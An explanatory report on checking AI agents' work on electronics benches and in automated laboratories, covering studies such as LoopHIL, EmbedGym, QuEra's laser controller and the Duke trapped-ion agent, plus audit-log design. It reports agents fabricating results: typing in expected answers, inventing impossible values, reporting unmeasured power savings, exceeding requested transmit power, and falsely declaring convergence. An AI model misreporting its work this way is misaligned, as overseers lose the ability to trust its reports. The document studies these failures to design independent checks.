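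Two of the protections would suit many benches. Software kept the test signal within 2 volts of zero, and the test stopped if the output was more than 3 decibels stronger than the input. A filter made only of resistors and capacitors can't amplify, so such a reading would mean a fault in the board or the wiring. An oscilloscope with its own electronics also measured the same signals as the main test system.

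However, the agent wrote the requirement, the acceptance program and the test, and it controlled both instruments. A person read the plan and agreed to it. If the agent had misunderstood what the filter was for, the board and the test would have contained the same mistake. The requirement also covered signals of up to 10 volts, but the test used only 2 volts. That probably matters little for a filter this simple, but on a board with an amplifier, a 2-volt test could miss distortion at 10 volts.

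Agents can increasingly operate commercial instruments too. Saleae's *Talk to your logic analyzer* advertises a direct connection from Claude or Codex to the company's logic analyser, which records when a pin switches on and off. This is useful for finding faults, but an agent that chooses the channel, threshold and moment of capture can also choose, perhaps by accident, the measurement that looks right. The final reading should therefore come from a script that the agent can't edit.

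### LoopHIL

A radio link works only if several devices agree on frequency, timing and packet format, and each device can appear to work on its own even when the link fails. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) describes a test bench for such links, built at the National University of Singapore. The harder tasks involved backscatter, in which a small tag sends data by reflecting another radio's signal instead of generating its own. The other radio emits a steady signal, called the carrier, and the tag switches its antenna to vary the reflection in a pattern. The receiver must pick out that reflection next to the much stronger carrier.

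LoopHIL is the software between the agent and the bench. It works in four steps.

1. The agent turns the request into a specification of frequency, power, bit rate and packet format. Software compares this with bench limits that the agent can't edit, then locks it. The agent may submit a new version, but not one below the task's minimum standard, so it can't make its own test easier.

2. The agent writes the firmware, then flashes and operates the devices through a fixed set of tools. It can run its own analysis scripts only in an isolated environment without USB, serial or network access, so the scripts give it no other route to a device.

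3. A fixed sequence of checks, called the verification ladder, takes its own measurements. It stops at the first failure, because an early fault can make later readings meaningless. It also measures the tag's signal relative to the carrier, so that an error in the carrier's frequency doesn't count against the tag.

4. The ladder reports which device failed and in which layer, with the measured value and a suggested fix. For example, a logic analyser on the tag's output pin can show whether the firmware produces the right pattern. If it does, the fault is probably in the radio hardware.

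Three models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI each did four tasks twice, once through LoopHIL and once as an ordinary coding agent with the same hardware attached. A separate check then decoded the recorded signals again and, on the hardest task, compared the agent's log with the receiver's output.

| Task | Completed without LoopHIL | Completed with LoopHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Steady carrier | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
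| Ordinary radio link | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Backscatter, decoded by a laboratory radio | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Backscatter, decoded by a commercial receiver | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Total | 13 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

The sample is small. LoopHIL gained six runs and lost none, and if it made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about 3% of the time. For the hardest task alone, the corresponding chance is one in eight. Both figures treat the runs as independent, although each model did all four tasks. LoopHIL also gave the agents expert notes and ready-made tools for the commercial receiver, so they didn't have to configure it from scratch. The improvement therefore can't all be due to the checks.

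Seven runs without LoopHIL and four with it ended in an unsupported claim, meaning that the reported result met the target but the separate check did not find it in the hardware or data. All 11 came from the two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which typed in the expected answer, reported values that no measurement could produce, or generated the "measurement" in software.

Unsupported claims fell from seven to four mostly because the small models failed less often, rather than because they reported failure more accurately. Without LoopHIL, all seven of their failed runs ended in an unsupported claim, and with it, four of five did. The four larger models made no such claims here, but large models did overclaim in Smyth and colleagues' document reviews, so using a larger model does not replace the separate check.

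LoopHIL is supposed to let an agent report success only after the ladder passes, yet some unsupported claims remained. This may be because the agent writes the results file itself. It would be safer to have software fill in the file from the ladder's measurements.

### Transmit power and the real receiver

On the carrier task, agents without LoopHIL transmitted up to about 19 decibels more power than the task requested. Decibels are logarithmic, so the ratio is

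10^(19/10) ≈ 79

An agent asked to transmit at 1 milliwatt could therefore have transmitted at about 79. The excess power can interfere with other equipment or break radio regulations, and the intended receiver may show no sign of it, since a stronger signal is usually easier to receive. With LoopHIL, every run transmitted at the requested power because code checked each command before it reached the radio.

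For the tag, however, LoopHIL calculates emissions from parameters that the firmware declares, and the firmware can behave differently. A laboratory can add a safeguard that doesn't depend on code. If a radio can emit at most 100 milliwatts and the experiment needs 1, a 20-decibel attenuator between the radio and the antenna limits the power reaching the antenna to 1 milliwatt.

Shah and colleagues also found that a link could pass the whole ladder and still fail with the commercial receiver, a Texas Instruments CC1310. The ladder checks that the firmware compiles, the pin switches and a laboratory radio decodes the packets, but that radio tolerates larger timing errors than the CC1310. If the tag's clock runs 0.5% fast, it is half a bit ahead after 100 bits, and a receiver that doesn't correct for the drift will be reading at the boundary between bits. The last functional test therefore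 has to use the same model of receiver that customers will use.

The problem became worse when the agents also had to save energy. On the hardest task, this goal cut completion with LoopHIL from five of six runs to one of six. Without LoopHIL, two of the six agents completed the energy version. Saving energy took time, and each power saving could shift the tag's timing. In one run, the agent moved packet creation from the processor to a dedicated circuit, but had to undo the change because the commercial receiver stopped decoding.

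In five of the six runs that measured the tag's power, the agent cut it by 19% to 96% and the tag still sent valid packets. But in three other runs the agent reported power figures it had never measured, and in one it reported a saving although power had risen. Making optimisation a separate job with its own time budget would be sensible. The agent would start from a saved working image, change one thing at a time, and repeat the test with the real receiver after each change.

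An agent benefits from better instruments only if it can use them. When the team added a logic analyser to the third task, the number of completed runs rose from four to five with LoopHIL but fell from three to two without LoopHIL. Only two of the six agents without LoopHIL captured anything with the analyser. One agent saw that the tag's processor wasn't running and blamed the wiring.

### Long-run tests

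None of these experiments ran a device for weeks, which is how long some faults take to appear. Firmware often keeps time by counting milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after 49.7 days. Code that handles this badly will pass a month-long test. An engineer can find the fault in minutes by starting the counter just below its maximum, and should use similar shortcuts to test for full memory and worn-out storage.

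Detecting random faults takes longer tests or more boards. If a device freezes once every 100 hours on average, a 24-hour test will miss the fault about 79% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it requires about 300 hours of testing, or 30 hours on each of ten boards if the fault doesn't depend on age. During the test, a separate device should record resets and supply current, since a frozen board can't report its own failure.

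### Simulated boards

Testing real boards is slow. The work by Li and colleagues required about 100 hours of human validation, which is a strong reason to let agents make most of their mistakes in simulation.

*EMBEDGYM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that runs the same compiled image an engineer would flash. It emulates the processor and connects it to a circuit simulator, virtual wireless devices and models of 41 components, such as sensors and displays. An agent can change a sensor's input, press a virtual button and read the state of any component. Eight AI models attempted 598 tasks under three conditions, and hidden tests graded the results.

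When the agents had only a compiler, 99.7% of runs produced firmware that built, but about a fifth of that firmware failed the hidden tests. Letting the agents run the firmware and read its text output raised the pass rate by only 0.9 percentage points, to 80.8%. With this output, 7.1% of runs went from failing to passing, but 6.1% went from passing to failing. When the agents could also change the inputs, the pass rate rose to 89.1%.

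In one task, an agent wrote a wrong control bit that left a light sensor unable to measure ultraviolet. The output showed zero, which is normal indoors, so the firmware looked correct. The agent found the error after it set the simulated ultraviolet to 1,500 and still read zero. Checks on a real bench should also change the input, for example by warming a temperature sensor with a finger, because a plausible reading under constant conditions is very weak evidence that the firmware works.

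Zhao and colleagues also examined 501 runs that still failed. In 43%, the agent overlooked a fault visible in the simulator's output, and in 35%, it never tried the case that failed. An agent that has tested its firmware may therefore have misread the output or tested the wrong cases.

To build the simulator and its tasks, people first chose the data sheets and other reference material and approved a hardware specification for each component. At the end, they wired up the real circuit and checked that the reference firmware behaved correctly. Agents did the work in between, and a reviewer from a different model family checked the component models and their tests. Human effort averaged 4.6 minutes per task over a set of 16 components.

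That is impressively little, and perhaps too little at the start. The 16 specifications contained 1,085 rows of registers, commands and timings, and the reviewer spent about 25 minutes on them, or about 1.4 seconds per row. Presumably the reviewer concentrated on the ambiguities that the agents had flagged. Later stages caught many errors. On the first type of board, 52 of the 58 repairs were to the tests rather than the simulator, and some of those tests had accepted hard-coded answers.

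The team checked the simulator by flashing 60 of the agents' programs onto physical boards, and 59 behaved as predicted. All 30 that had passed in simulation also worked on the boards, although with 30 examples the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. The exception was a compass program that failed in simulation but worked on the bench. According to the data sheet, the chip holds its readings until software has read all three axes, and the program read only two. The board carried a compatible copy of the chip without this requirement. A product with the original chip would presumably have frozen, so in this case the simulation was the better test. A bench test also covers only the parts on the board tested, so a change of supplier is a reason to repeat it.

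In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can check control firmware they wrote from a plain description. The firmware ran on an emulated ESP32, a common low-cost chip, and controlled five simulated processes, from filling a tank to operating a pressure vessel with a door interlock. Seven models did each task three times under each of four conditions, for 420 runs.

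In the main condition, the agents could write and run their own tests but could submit only once. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs, and the best locally run model, Qwen3.5-27B, passed nine. An agent's own tests can pass even though its firmware misses a requirement. In the tank task, for example, an agent might test that the pump starts below 30 and stops above 80, but not that it keeps its previous state in between or stops when the sensor data is more than a second old.

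Adding up the seven models' results shows how little the agents' own tests contributed.

| Condition | Passed, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| One submission, no testing tools | 37 |
| One submission, agent writes its own tests | 39 |
| Repeated submissions, told only pass or fail | 48 |
| Repeated submissions, told what failed | 56 |

Feedback from tests that the agent didn't write helped more, although part of the gain came from having several attempts. But an agent that repairs its firmware until it passes a test may produce firmware that works for little besides that test, so a laboratory that gives its agent such feedback should hold back some tests for a final check.

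The ESP32 study leaves out much of the hardware. Sensor readings reach the firmware as lines of text, such as "SENSE LEVEL 25", and the firmware replies with lines such as "ACT PUMP ON", so the tests can't detect a relay wired backwards or a command sent to the wrong pin. García-Carrasco and colleagues list sensor jitter, communication delays, watchdog behaviour and start-up transients among the effects that only real hardware can fully reveal.

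EmbedGym covers pins and circuits, but its virtual wireless devices don't send signals through the air. Its test clock also starts when the application does, so its tests don't cover what the pins do before that. Simulation is good for finding logic errors, and code that passes in simulation is ready to be tested on a physical board.

### A bench checklist

Software can perform several of these checks, but a named person, not the agent, should sign each line before the work moves on.

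| When | What to confirm | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Before power | Every connected part accepts the board's voltages | An engineer who did not draw the schematic |
| Before power | The supply has a current limit, and it works | Bench engineer |
| Before the first flash | The bootloader is protected, and an attempt to overwrite it fails | Firmware engineer |
| Before the first flash | The recovery image restores the board after an interrupted flash | Firmware engineer |
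| Before the first run | The motor, heater or other load is disconnected | Bench engineer |
| Before the first run | The expected results are in a file that the agent can't edit | The person who requested the work |
| Before any transmission | The attenuator is in place, and the highest possible output is legal | Radio engineer |
| Before connecting the load | Outputs stay off from power-on until the firmware sets them | Bench engineer |
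| Before release | The final image works with the real receiving device | A tester who did not supervise the agent |
| Before release | The long-run test ended without unexplained resets | Project lead |

The current limit should be a little above what the board needs. If a board draws 80 milliamps at 5 volts and the limit is 150 milliamps, a fault can draw at most 0.75 watts from the supply. With a 3-amp limit, the same fault could draw 15 watts. Wi-Fi boards draw current in short bursts several times their average, so a limit based on the average may restart the board whenever it transmits. An agent could easily mistake these restarts for a bug in its code.

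The bootloader is the small program that runs first and starts the main firmware. Protecting it from the running firmware may not be enough, because a debug probe can erase the whole memory of many chips. The agent's flashing tool should therefore write only to the application's part of memory and have no command for setting one-time fuses, which can't be reversed. The engineer should test the recovery image, a simple program known to work, by interrupting a flash and then using it to restore the board.

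The load stays disconnected for the first run partly because the agent's code doesn't control the pins as soon as the board powers on. Zhao and colleagues measured a delay between power-on and the start of the application of 4 microseconds on one family of chips, but 402 to 502 milliseconds on the ESP32-S3. During that longer delay, a pin that drifts high could start a motor, however good the firmware is. A resistor that holds the pin low prevents this, and the engineer can check with an oscilloscope that the pin stays low before connecting the motor.

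## Verifying laboratory results and their interpretation

A reviewer can check a laboratory result by checking each step from the instrument reading to the scientific claim. There is usually no specification to test the result against, as there is for a circuit board, because the experiment was meant to find out something nobody knew. Checking the steps takes work whoever runs the equipment. According to *A User's Guide to Your First Self-Driving Liquid Handling Lab* (2025), most methods need substantial refinement, calibration and validation before their data are reliable.

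### From a reading to a claim

Suppose that after the overnight chemical screen, the agent claims that compound 217 blocks an enzyme. The evidence is a fluorescence reading of 520 from one well. The claim depends on seven assumptions, and each has its own check.

| Assumption | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reader measures light correctly | Calibration with a reference plate | Liquid in the wrong well |
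| The signal comes from the reaction | Blanks and control wells | A fault that affects only compound wells |
| The effect would appear again | Replicates on different days | An error that every repeat shares |
| The calculation is right | Reanalysis of the raw data by other software | Bad raw data |
| The scale is right | A reference standard of known strength | Interference from one particular compound |
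| The compound acts on the enzyme and not on the test | A second method | An impurity that acts in both methods |
| The finding means what the report claims | Expert judgment | Anything the expert hasn't thought of |

Calibration and blanks affect the result through the arithmetic. If uninhibited wells read 1,000 and blanks without enzyme read 200, then

inhibition = (1,000 − 520) / (1,000 − 200) = 60%

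An agent that forgot to subtract the blank would calculate 48%. If the plate reader gave values 10% too high throughout, the error would cancel. But if the detector's response flattens near the top of its range, so that it shows 900 instead of 1,000, the calculated inhibition is 54%. Calibration at a single brightness wouldn't reveal this, so the reference plate needs several brightness levels. Carnegie Mellon's agent had to rerun its dye plate because of the same kind of flattening.

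Control wells can look perfect even when many other wells on the plate have failed. Recursion's *Improving Wet Lab Automation with Computer Vision* describes a dispenser that uses sound to move tiny volumes of liquid and misses wells when the plates are slightly misaligned. The machine doesn't detect the misses, and scientists found out a week later, when 20–30% of the wells were unusable. In the enzyme test, a well that never received its enzyme would read about 200 and look like complete inhibition, so the agent would rank its compound among the best. Photographing each plate right after dispensing could reveal a missed well in time to repeat it.

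Replicates are easy to count wrongly. Suppose repeat wells on one plate differ by a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and results from different days differ by a further 6. Twenty wells on one plate give a standard error of

√(6² + 4²/20) ≈ 6.1 points

while one well on each of three days gives

√((6² + 4²)/3) ≈ 4.2 points

The three wells are better evidence than the twenty. But an agent that looks only at the scatter on its one plate will report 4/√20, or about 0.9 points, making the result look far more certain than it is. Automation makes this mistake more tempting because it makes wells easy to add but can't shorten the wait for more days of data.

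Other software can easily repeat the analysis if the laboratory has kept the raw files. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw chemical data and a two-sentence prompt. It calculated a purity of 96.4%; the laboratory's own figure was 96.33%. Such close agreement is good evidence that neither analysis contains a large arithmetical error, but it doesn't verify the sample, because both analyses started from the same files. If someone had injected the wrong vial, both would have given the purity of the wrong compound.

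A reference standard tests more of the measurement chain, because it passes through the same pipettes, reader and software as the samples. It works best under a coded name, because an agent that knows a well should show 50% inhibition can, without bad intent, treat 41% as an outlier and repeat the measurement until the result looks right. If a person adds five coded standards and keeps the key to the codes, the agent has no reason to handle them differently from the samples.

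The second method should fail for different reasons from the first. Suppose the first method identifies 100 apparent successes, of which 30 are real. If the second method confirms 90% of the real successes and 10% of the false ones, it passes 27 real and 7 false, so 79% of the confirmed successes are real. Now suppose both methods rely on fluorescence, and half of the 70 false successes come from compounds that interfere with it in the same way each time. All 35 of those pass, along with 3 or 4 of the other false successes, and only 41% of the confirmed successes are real. Measuring the enzyme's product directly by mass spectrometry would avoid most of these shared errors.

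The table lists the expert last, but consulting one earlier takes less effort, as when chemists reviewed the Toronto plate before anyone prepared it. After the run, the most useful question for an expert is what else would have produced the same data. "The compound clumps and traps the enzyme" is a good answer because the lab can test it by adding a little detergent, which breaks up most clumps, and seeing whether the effect disappears.

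### Tetsuwan's evaporating wells

Sometimes a measurement is accurate and repeatable but partly reflects something else. Tetsuwan sells software that compiles experiments described in ordinary language into robot commands. To do this well, the software has to predict how precisely the robot will dispense a given liquid. The company ran a campaign of 9,143 dispenses to improve that prediction, covering 300 types of transfer and 1,508 conditions. The campaign used four liquids, according to noze.

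*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a secondhand account of the company's report, gives an estimate that evaporation at the plate edges caused roughly a third of the variation. The effect is well known, but its size surprised the team. It can affect a large part of the data, because 36 of the wells on a standard 96-well plate are on the edge, and it is hard to see in a summary. If the third refers to variance, removing evaporation would cut the standard deviation by only 18%, since √(2/3) is about 0.82.

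To correct its measurements, the team subtracted background readings, filled the wells beforehand so that they all held the same volume, excluded readings spoiled by bubbles, and randomised the order of the dispenses. Randomising the order is the easiest of these steps to copy and perhaps the most important. If a robot always fills the outer wells first, those wells also have the longest time to dry, and no later analysis can separate the effect of a well's position from the effect of drying time. An agent could then model evaporation accurately but present the result as a model of pipetting. The company says most of the project's effort went into designing the experiment rather than the model.

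The finished model predicted precision about 12% better than the manufacturer's data sheet. Tetsuwan reports that it beat the data sheet in 33 of 45 sessions kept back for testing, while Anthropic's account gives 31. If the model were no better than the data sheet, a result at least as lopsided as 33 would occur about 0.25% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 31 about 1.6%. Either count supports the conclusion that the model is better, but the significance level in Anthropic's account, about 0.001, doesn't match its count of 31.

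### The A-Lab's new materials

The dispute over Berkeley's A-Lab is the best-known case of a result that failed at the interpretation stage. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in Nature that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from calculations that predicted which crystals would be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured how each product scattered X-rays. Software compared each pattern with the one expected for the target and counted the synthesis as a success if the target appeared to make up most of the sample.

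In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They objected, among other things, that the automated fitting was unreliable and that some calculated patterns matched the measurements poorly as a result.

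Another objection was that the calculations ignored disorder. They assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but in many real materials two similar metals share the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions have the same composition and produce the same strong peaks in the X-ray pattern, but ordering usually adds some weak ones. Without those weak peaks, the data don't show that the ordered compound exists, and the disordered version is often already known. Leeman and colleagues judged that this problem probably affected two-thirds of the claimed successes.

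Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, defended the work. He accepted that a person could fit the patterns better, but said the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

To some extent the two sides were defending different claims. One was that robots can plan and carry out inorganic syntheses without people, which could be true even if every product was already known. The other was that the 41 compounds were new. This second claim made the headlines but had the weaker checks. The software tested whether each sample resembled its target, without giving enough weight to known materials that would have looked much the same. Measuring the elements in the sample wouldn't have shown whether a compound was new, since the target and the known material contain the same ones. An expert would have had to look for the weak peaks, or use neutrons for metals that X-rays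 can't easily distinguish, and then search the literature for related disordered materials.

If an expert needs half a day to check each pattern, 41 patterns take about four working weeks, longer than the laboratory took to make the samples. A laboratory in this position could check ten patterns at random before announcing any results. If two-thirds of the claims were wrong, ten checks would almost certainly reveal the problem.

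### QuEra's laser controller

QuEra's laser work is easier to judge than the A-Lab's because the laser should return to one particular frequency, which is known in advance. But the result can still be misjudged, because the laser settles most easily at certain separate frequencies, called modes, and after a disturbance it can settle stably in the wrong one. It then looks locked but no longer controls the atoms properly.

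QuEra's controller reports success only when the signal from an optical cavity shows that the laser is locked and a measurement of the absolute wavelength matches the target. Both checks are needed because the cavity responds in the same way at many evenly spaced frequencies, so its signal can't show which of them the laser is locked to. A wavelength meter can, but it is usually too coarse to show that the lock is tight.

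An earlier script, written by four specialists, copied what a person does at the bench. noze reports that it worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds. Claude replaced the fixed sequence with a decision tree that reads the instruments first and adjusts only what needs adjusting. By the end of the overnight development run, the decision tree recovered the lock in about six seconds with 96% success.

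The team then tested the controller with no agent involved. They disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each, for instance by blocking the beam, shaking the equipment or adding electrical noise. The controller received no information about the disturbances. It brought the laser back to the right frequency in 695 of the 700 trials. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds when the wavelength had not changed and 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest faults, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert. QuEra traces the five failures to a single condition of the test rig. The controller did not report success in any of them.

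All these figures come from QuEra, which has a commercial interest in them and says its own engineers decided what counted as proof. QuEra also says the work on the earlier script took two to three weeks, while *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* notes that Anthropic's announcement gives several months. This discrepancy doesn't affect the figure of 695, but an outside group repeating even 100 of the trials would add more confidence than QuEra running another 700.

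### Checking a finished program

The controller that runs on the bench is an ordinary program with no language model in it, so it is much easier to check than the agent that wrote it. The program stays the same until somebody edits it, so all 700 trials tested the same thing, and the result will still apply next month if the equipment hasn't changed. An agent's behaviour can vary between runs on the same task, and it also depends on what is already in its conversation and which version of the model the vendor is supplying. Seven hundred successes by a live agent would therefore be a weaker basis than the program's trials for predicting behaviour in a new situation.

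An engineer can also read the program. If it can report success only after checking both measurements, then a false report requires one of the measurements to be wrong, whatever disturbed the laser. No number of trials could establish that for faults nobody tried. The remaining risk is a wrong measurement, for example because the wavelength meter has drifted or a reading was taken before the last adjustment. QuEra's post does not mention a second wavelength meter for scoring the trials. If the same meter was used both to guide the controller and to score the trials, the results would not have shown any drift in it.

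A fixed program has a weakness too, because it can't improvise. An agent that meets an unfamiliar fault may work something out, while the program can only try the branches it has and report failure. The program's behaviour is probably better for an unattended laser.

### The rule of three

Zero false reports in 700 trials doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

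(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. With 700 trials, QuEra can say with 95% confidence that the rate of false reports is below 3/700, or about 0.43%. The 0.5% upper limit on false rejections by Duke's safety filter comes from the same calculation.

The bound covers only faults like the seven kinds tested, in the proportions in which the team produced them. Each kind had 100 trials, so the bound for any one kind is 3%. QuEra also has some evidence on faults the team didn't stage, because the testbed was in a working laboratory where people walked past. Over several weeks the laser jumped to another mode by itself 43 times, and the controller recovered it every time. These faults are more realistic than the staged ones, but with only 43 of them, the true failure rate could still be about 7%.

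The estimate of how often the controller falsely reports success depends on what counts as a trial. The controller can make this error only while the laser is in the wrong state, and just five trials ended that way. Five is too few for the rule of three, but an exact calculation shows that a controller that misreported 45% of such failures would still have a 5% chance of reporting all five correctly. The controller presumably rejected wrong modes many more times while searching for the right one. The number of those rejections would be the most informative figure QuEra could publish.

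Whether 0.43% is low enough depends on how often the controller will run. Suppose a company has ten lasers and each loses its lock ten times a week. That makes 5,200 recoveries a year, and at 0.43% about 22 would end in a false report. To show that the rate is below one false report a year, the company would need 3 × 5,200 = 15,600 trials without one. At a minute each, they would take about 11 days, which is feasible for a program that runs unattended.

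### A measurement the tuning could not touch

The agent also tuned the lock, and it remains part of that process. QuEra doesn't yet have a finished tuning program to test, but it could test the agent's output, a set of 12 numbers that stay fixed once the agent has chosen them.

The signal that the agent was optimising is a poor check on those numbers. A feedback loop pushes its own error signal towards zero. If the detector adds noise, the loop copies that noise onto the laser to cancel it, so the error signal looks quiet while the light gets noisier. Detecting this requires measuring the light with a detector outside the loop.

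The final comparison therefore used an instrument that the optimisation could not affect, and it measured the noise that reaches the atoms. The agent's settings and a specialist's fresh manual tune were indistinguishable over most of the range. Near 220 kilohertz, however, the manual tune had left a resonance where the loop added noise, making the laser noisier than with no lock. The agent's settings reduced this resonance about a thousandfold. A measure related to the laser's linewidth, the spread of its frequencies, improved from 58 to 21 kilohertz.

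That last improvement is a factor of 2.8, much smaller than the tenfold gain on the signal the agent was optimising, but it is more relevant to somebody using the laser. According to QuEra, the specialist missed the resonance because it doesn't show up on the instruments people normally watch while tuning, whereas the agent recalculated the whole noise spectrum after every change. A specialist with the same spectrum on screen might have found the resonance too, so the comparison supports measuring the whole spectrum at least as much as it supports using an agent.

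Before this comparison, QuEra had run the laser on the agent's settings for about 19 hours, and the lock never dropped. At the pre-tuning rate of 1.6 drops an hour, it would have dropped about 30 times, so the lock has clearly improved. Its current reliability is less certain. The rule of three also applies to time, so with no drops in 19 hours, the true rate could be as high as 3/19 per hour, or about one drop every six hours. QuEra wants future machines to run programs for days. To show that the lock drops less than once a week, it would need three weeks without a drop.

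The agent later tuned the laser at a second wavelength in one unattended night, leaving it about ten times quieter than when the agent started. Nobody has reported a specialist's tune at that wavelength for comparison.

### When the agent declares that it has finished

As at QuEra, specialists at the Duke trapped-ion laboratory sometimes had to redirect the agent. Wang and colleagues report that it completed four of five routine calibrations without scientific advice. For the other, cooling the ions' motion, the specialists told it to take more measurements per point, scan across each peak instead of reading one spot, and accept a result only when the fitted curve agreed with the data to within the expected error.

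The agent needed repeated advice on a harder task. The magnetic field from mains electricity, which oscillates at 60 hertz and its multiples, disturbs the ions. The agent had to cancel this field by driving a coil with an opposing signal. It judged success by the coherence time, which is roughly how long an ion keeps its quantum state.

The agent began by adjusting the size and delay of the whole signal. This helped a good deal, then stopped helping because the coil and its amplifier shift each harmonic by a different amount. If they shift the 60-hertz part by 30 degrees and the 180-hertz part by 40, for example, a delay of 1.4 milliseconds corrects the first but moves the second by 90 degrees, so no single delay can correct both. The agent still kept refining the two adjustments and repeatedly declared that it had converged. The operators had to direct it to correct each harmonic separately.

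The operators also corrected the agent's interpretation. Without compensation, the signal from the ions faded within about 180 microseconds and then partly came back, which is typical of a regular disturbance. The agent had fitted its usual curve, which assumes that the signal fades and does not return. In other cases, the operators spotted flaws in the fits that would have made the coherence time look longer than it was.

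The team later asked the same model four of the questions behind this advice in a fresh conversation, and it answered all four correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had the knowledge but failed to use it. They argue that a long conversation about tuning two settings makes more tuning the most natural continuation, so the model keeps going where a person would stop and reconsider. They call this context saturation and caution that the evidence comes from a single campaign with particular versions of the model.

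The question itself may also be part of the explanation, because a well-posed question already contains much of the answer. Somebody who asks how to correct harmonics that shift by different amounts has already noticed that they do, which was the hard part. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a fresh conversation can't test whether the model would recognise that its approach was exhausted. A better test would give a fresh session the raw data and the original goal, with no hint that anything is wrong.

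Gihan Panapitiya of the AutoLabs team saw a related problem at PNNL. He told R&D World that the model tends to lose track of its original instructions as a conversation grows, so the team divided the work among agents that each start with their own instructions. Losing track of instructions differs somewhat from clinging to a method, but a fresh start is an easy remedy for both. Wang and colleagues suggest restarting at intervals and having software trigger a review whenever a fit is poor. They also plan a separate supervising agent that never takes part in the detailed work, though they haven't yet tested one.

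A comparison with a second method of avoiding mains noise gave more convincing evidence that the finished compensation worked than the agent's own declarations did. The second method starts every measurement at the same point in the mains cycle, so that the field is the same each time. It gave a coherence time of 1,497 ± 79 microseconds, compared with 1,483 ± 73 for the agent's compensation alone and 1,436 ± 75 for both together. The two methods gave similar results when used separately, although they work in different ways. Adding the timing method to the compensation did not lengthen the coherence time further, which it should have done if the compensation had left much of the field in place.

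The timing method could also have shown when to stop. It measures how long coherence can last without mains noise, a limit the agent can't change by adjusting the coil. A laboratory that measures this limit first can have fixed software compare every claim of convergence with it. If the limit is 1,500 microseconds and the agent stops at 900, it has more work to do, whatever its fitted curve looks like.

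## Keeping records that show what happened

A physicist who doubts the Duke agent's coherence time of 1,483 microseconds has to find the measurements, the settings at the time, and the calculation that produced the figure, because asking the agent can't settle the matter. She would look in the audit log, a time-ordered record that people and software can add to but not alter.

Someone who wasn't there should be able to tell from the log who asked for the work, what a person approved, what command went to the device, what the device did, what the sensor measured, and how the reported number was calculated from that measurement. Helleckes and colleagues want something similar in bioprocessing, with logs that show what the system measured, proposed and carried out. A log of tool calls covers only the commands and replies, so the approval and the calculation need separate entries.

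### The agent's account and the device's

The agent's conversation is a poor record of physical events because a model generated the text, even if it is readable and appears to explain everything. "I held the sample at 39 °C for five minutes" may describe a plan, or be based only on an "OK" from a driver. The agent's written reasoning is no better as evidence of physical events, and it may not even show how the agent reached a decision. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

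The conversation is still worth keeping because it shows what information the agent had when it sent a strange command. The log should mark its contents as claims and store them apart from the device events. Refused requests belong with the device-side records. The microscope server that dos Reis and Dravid built records each refusal with the request the agent sent, not the agent's later explanation. They also record a named procedure, its settings, the sequence of tool calls and the results as one unit, so a reader doesn't have to piece a session together from separate calls.

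Device-side records are useful as a check only if the agent can't write to them. An agent clearing disk space or repairing what looks like a corrupted file could delete the only evidence of its mistake without meaning to hide anything. Device controllers should therefore send events straight to a separate computer that accepts new entries and has no command for changing old ones. If an instrument can't send events, a camera or a power meter can at least show when it ran.

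A laboratory can detect later changes to a file by using a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a different code. If every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, nobody can alter entry 300 without breaking the link to entry 301. An administrator could still hide a change by recalculating all the later hashes, so the laboratory should send the newest one to somebody outside the group each day. These steps show only that an entry hasn't changed since the device or the agent wrote it, not that it was true.

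### One entry, field by field

In the overnight chemical screen, the agent claimed that compound 217 blocks an enzyme, based on a calculated inhibition of 60%. The entry below covers the plate reading used to calculate that figure. The details are invented and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Example | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and link | 4,812; hash of entry 4,811 is 9c1e | Shows later changes and missing entries |
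| Requested by | M. Okafor, screen 31 | Somebody can explain what the work was for |
| Approval | L. Brandt, plan 31, version 2, 30 November, 16:20 | Ties the action to the text a person saw |
| Agent | Vendor's model version; prompt version 14; session 7 | An update can change the agent's behaviour |
| Command sent | Read plate 2, fluorescence, gain 60 | The agent may describe it differently |
| Refusals | Gain 90 refused at 21:13; maximum is 70 | Shows how often the limits were needed |
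| Software | Driver 2.4.1; reader firmware hash 7be0 | A changed conversion can change the result |
| Device events | Command received 21:14:02; plate in 21:14:09; finished 21:16:31 | "Received" doesn't mean "finished" |
| Clock | Reader 0.4 seconds behind the laboratory's time server | Puts events from different devices in order |
| Sample | Plate P-0231, read by scanner; well F09, filled from rack slot 3, position C1 | A name typed by the agent may be wrong |
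| Calibration | Reference plate passed 24 November; next due 24 December | Shows whether the reading can be trusted |
| Human interventions | Entry 4,377: T. Silva cleared a jam, 18:32 | People change things the agent can't see |
| Raw file | plate2.csv, hash e51a | Allows a new analysis of the same data |
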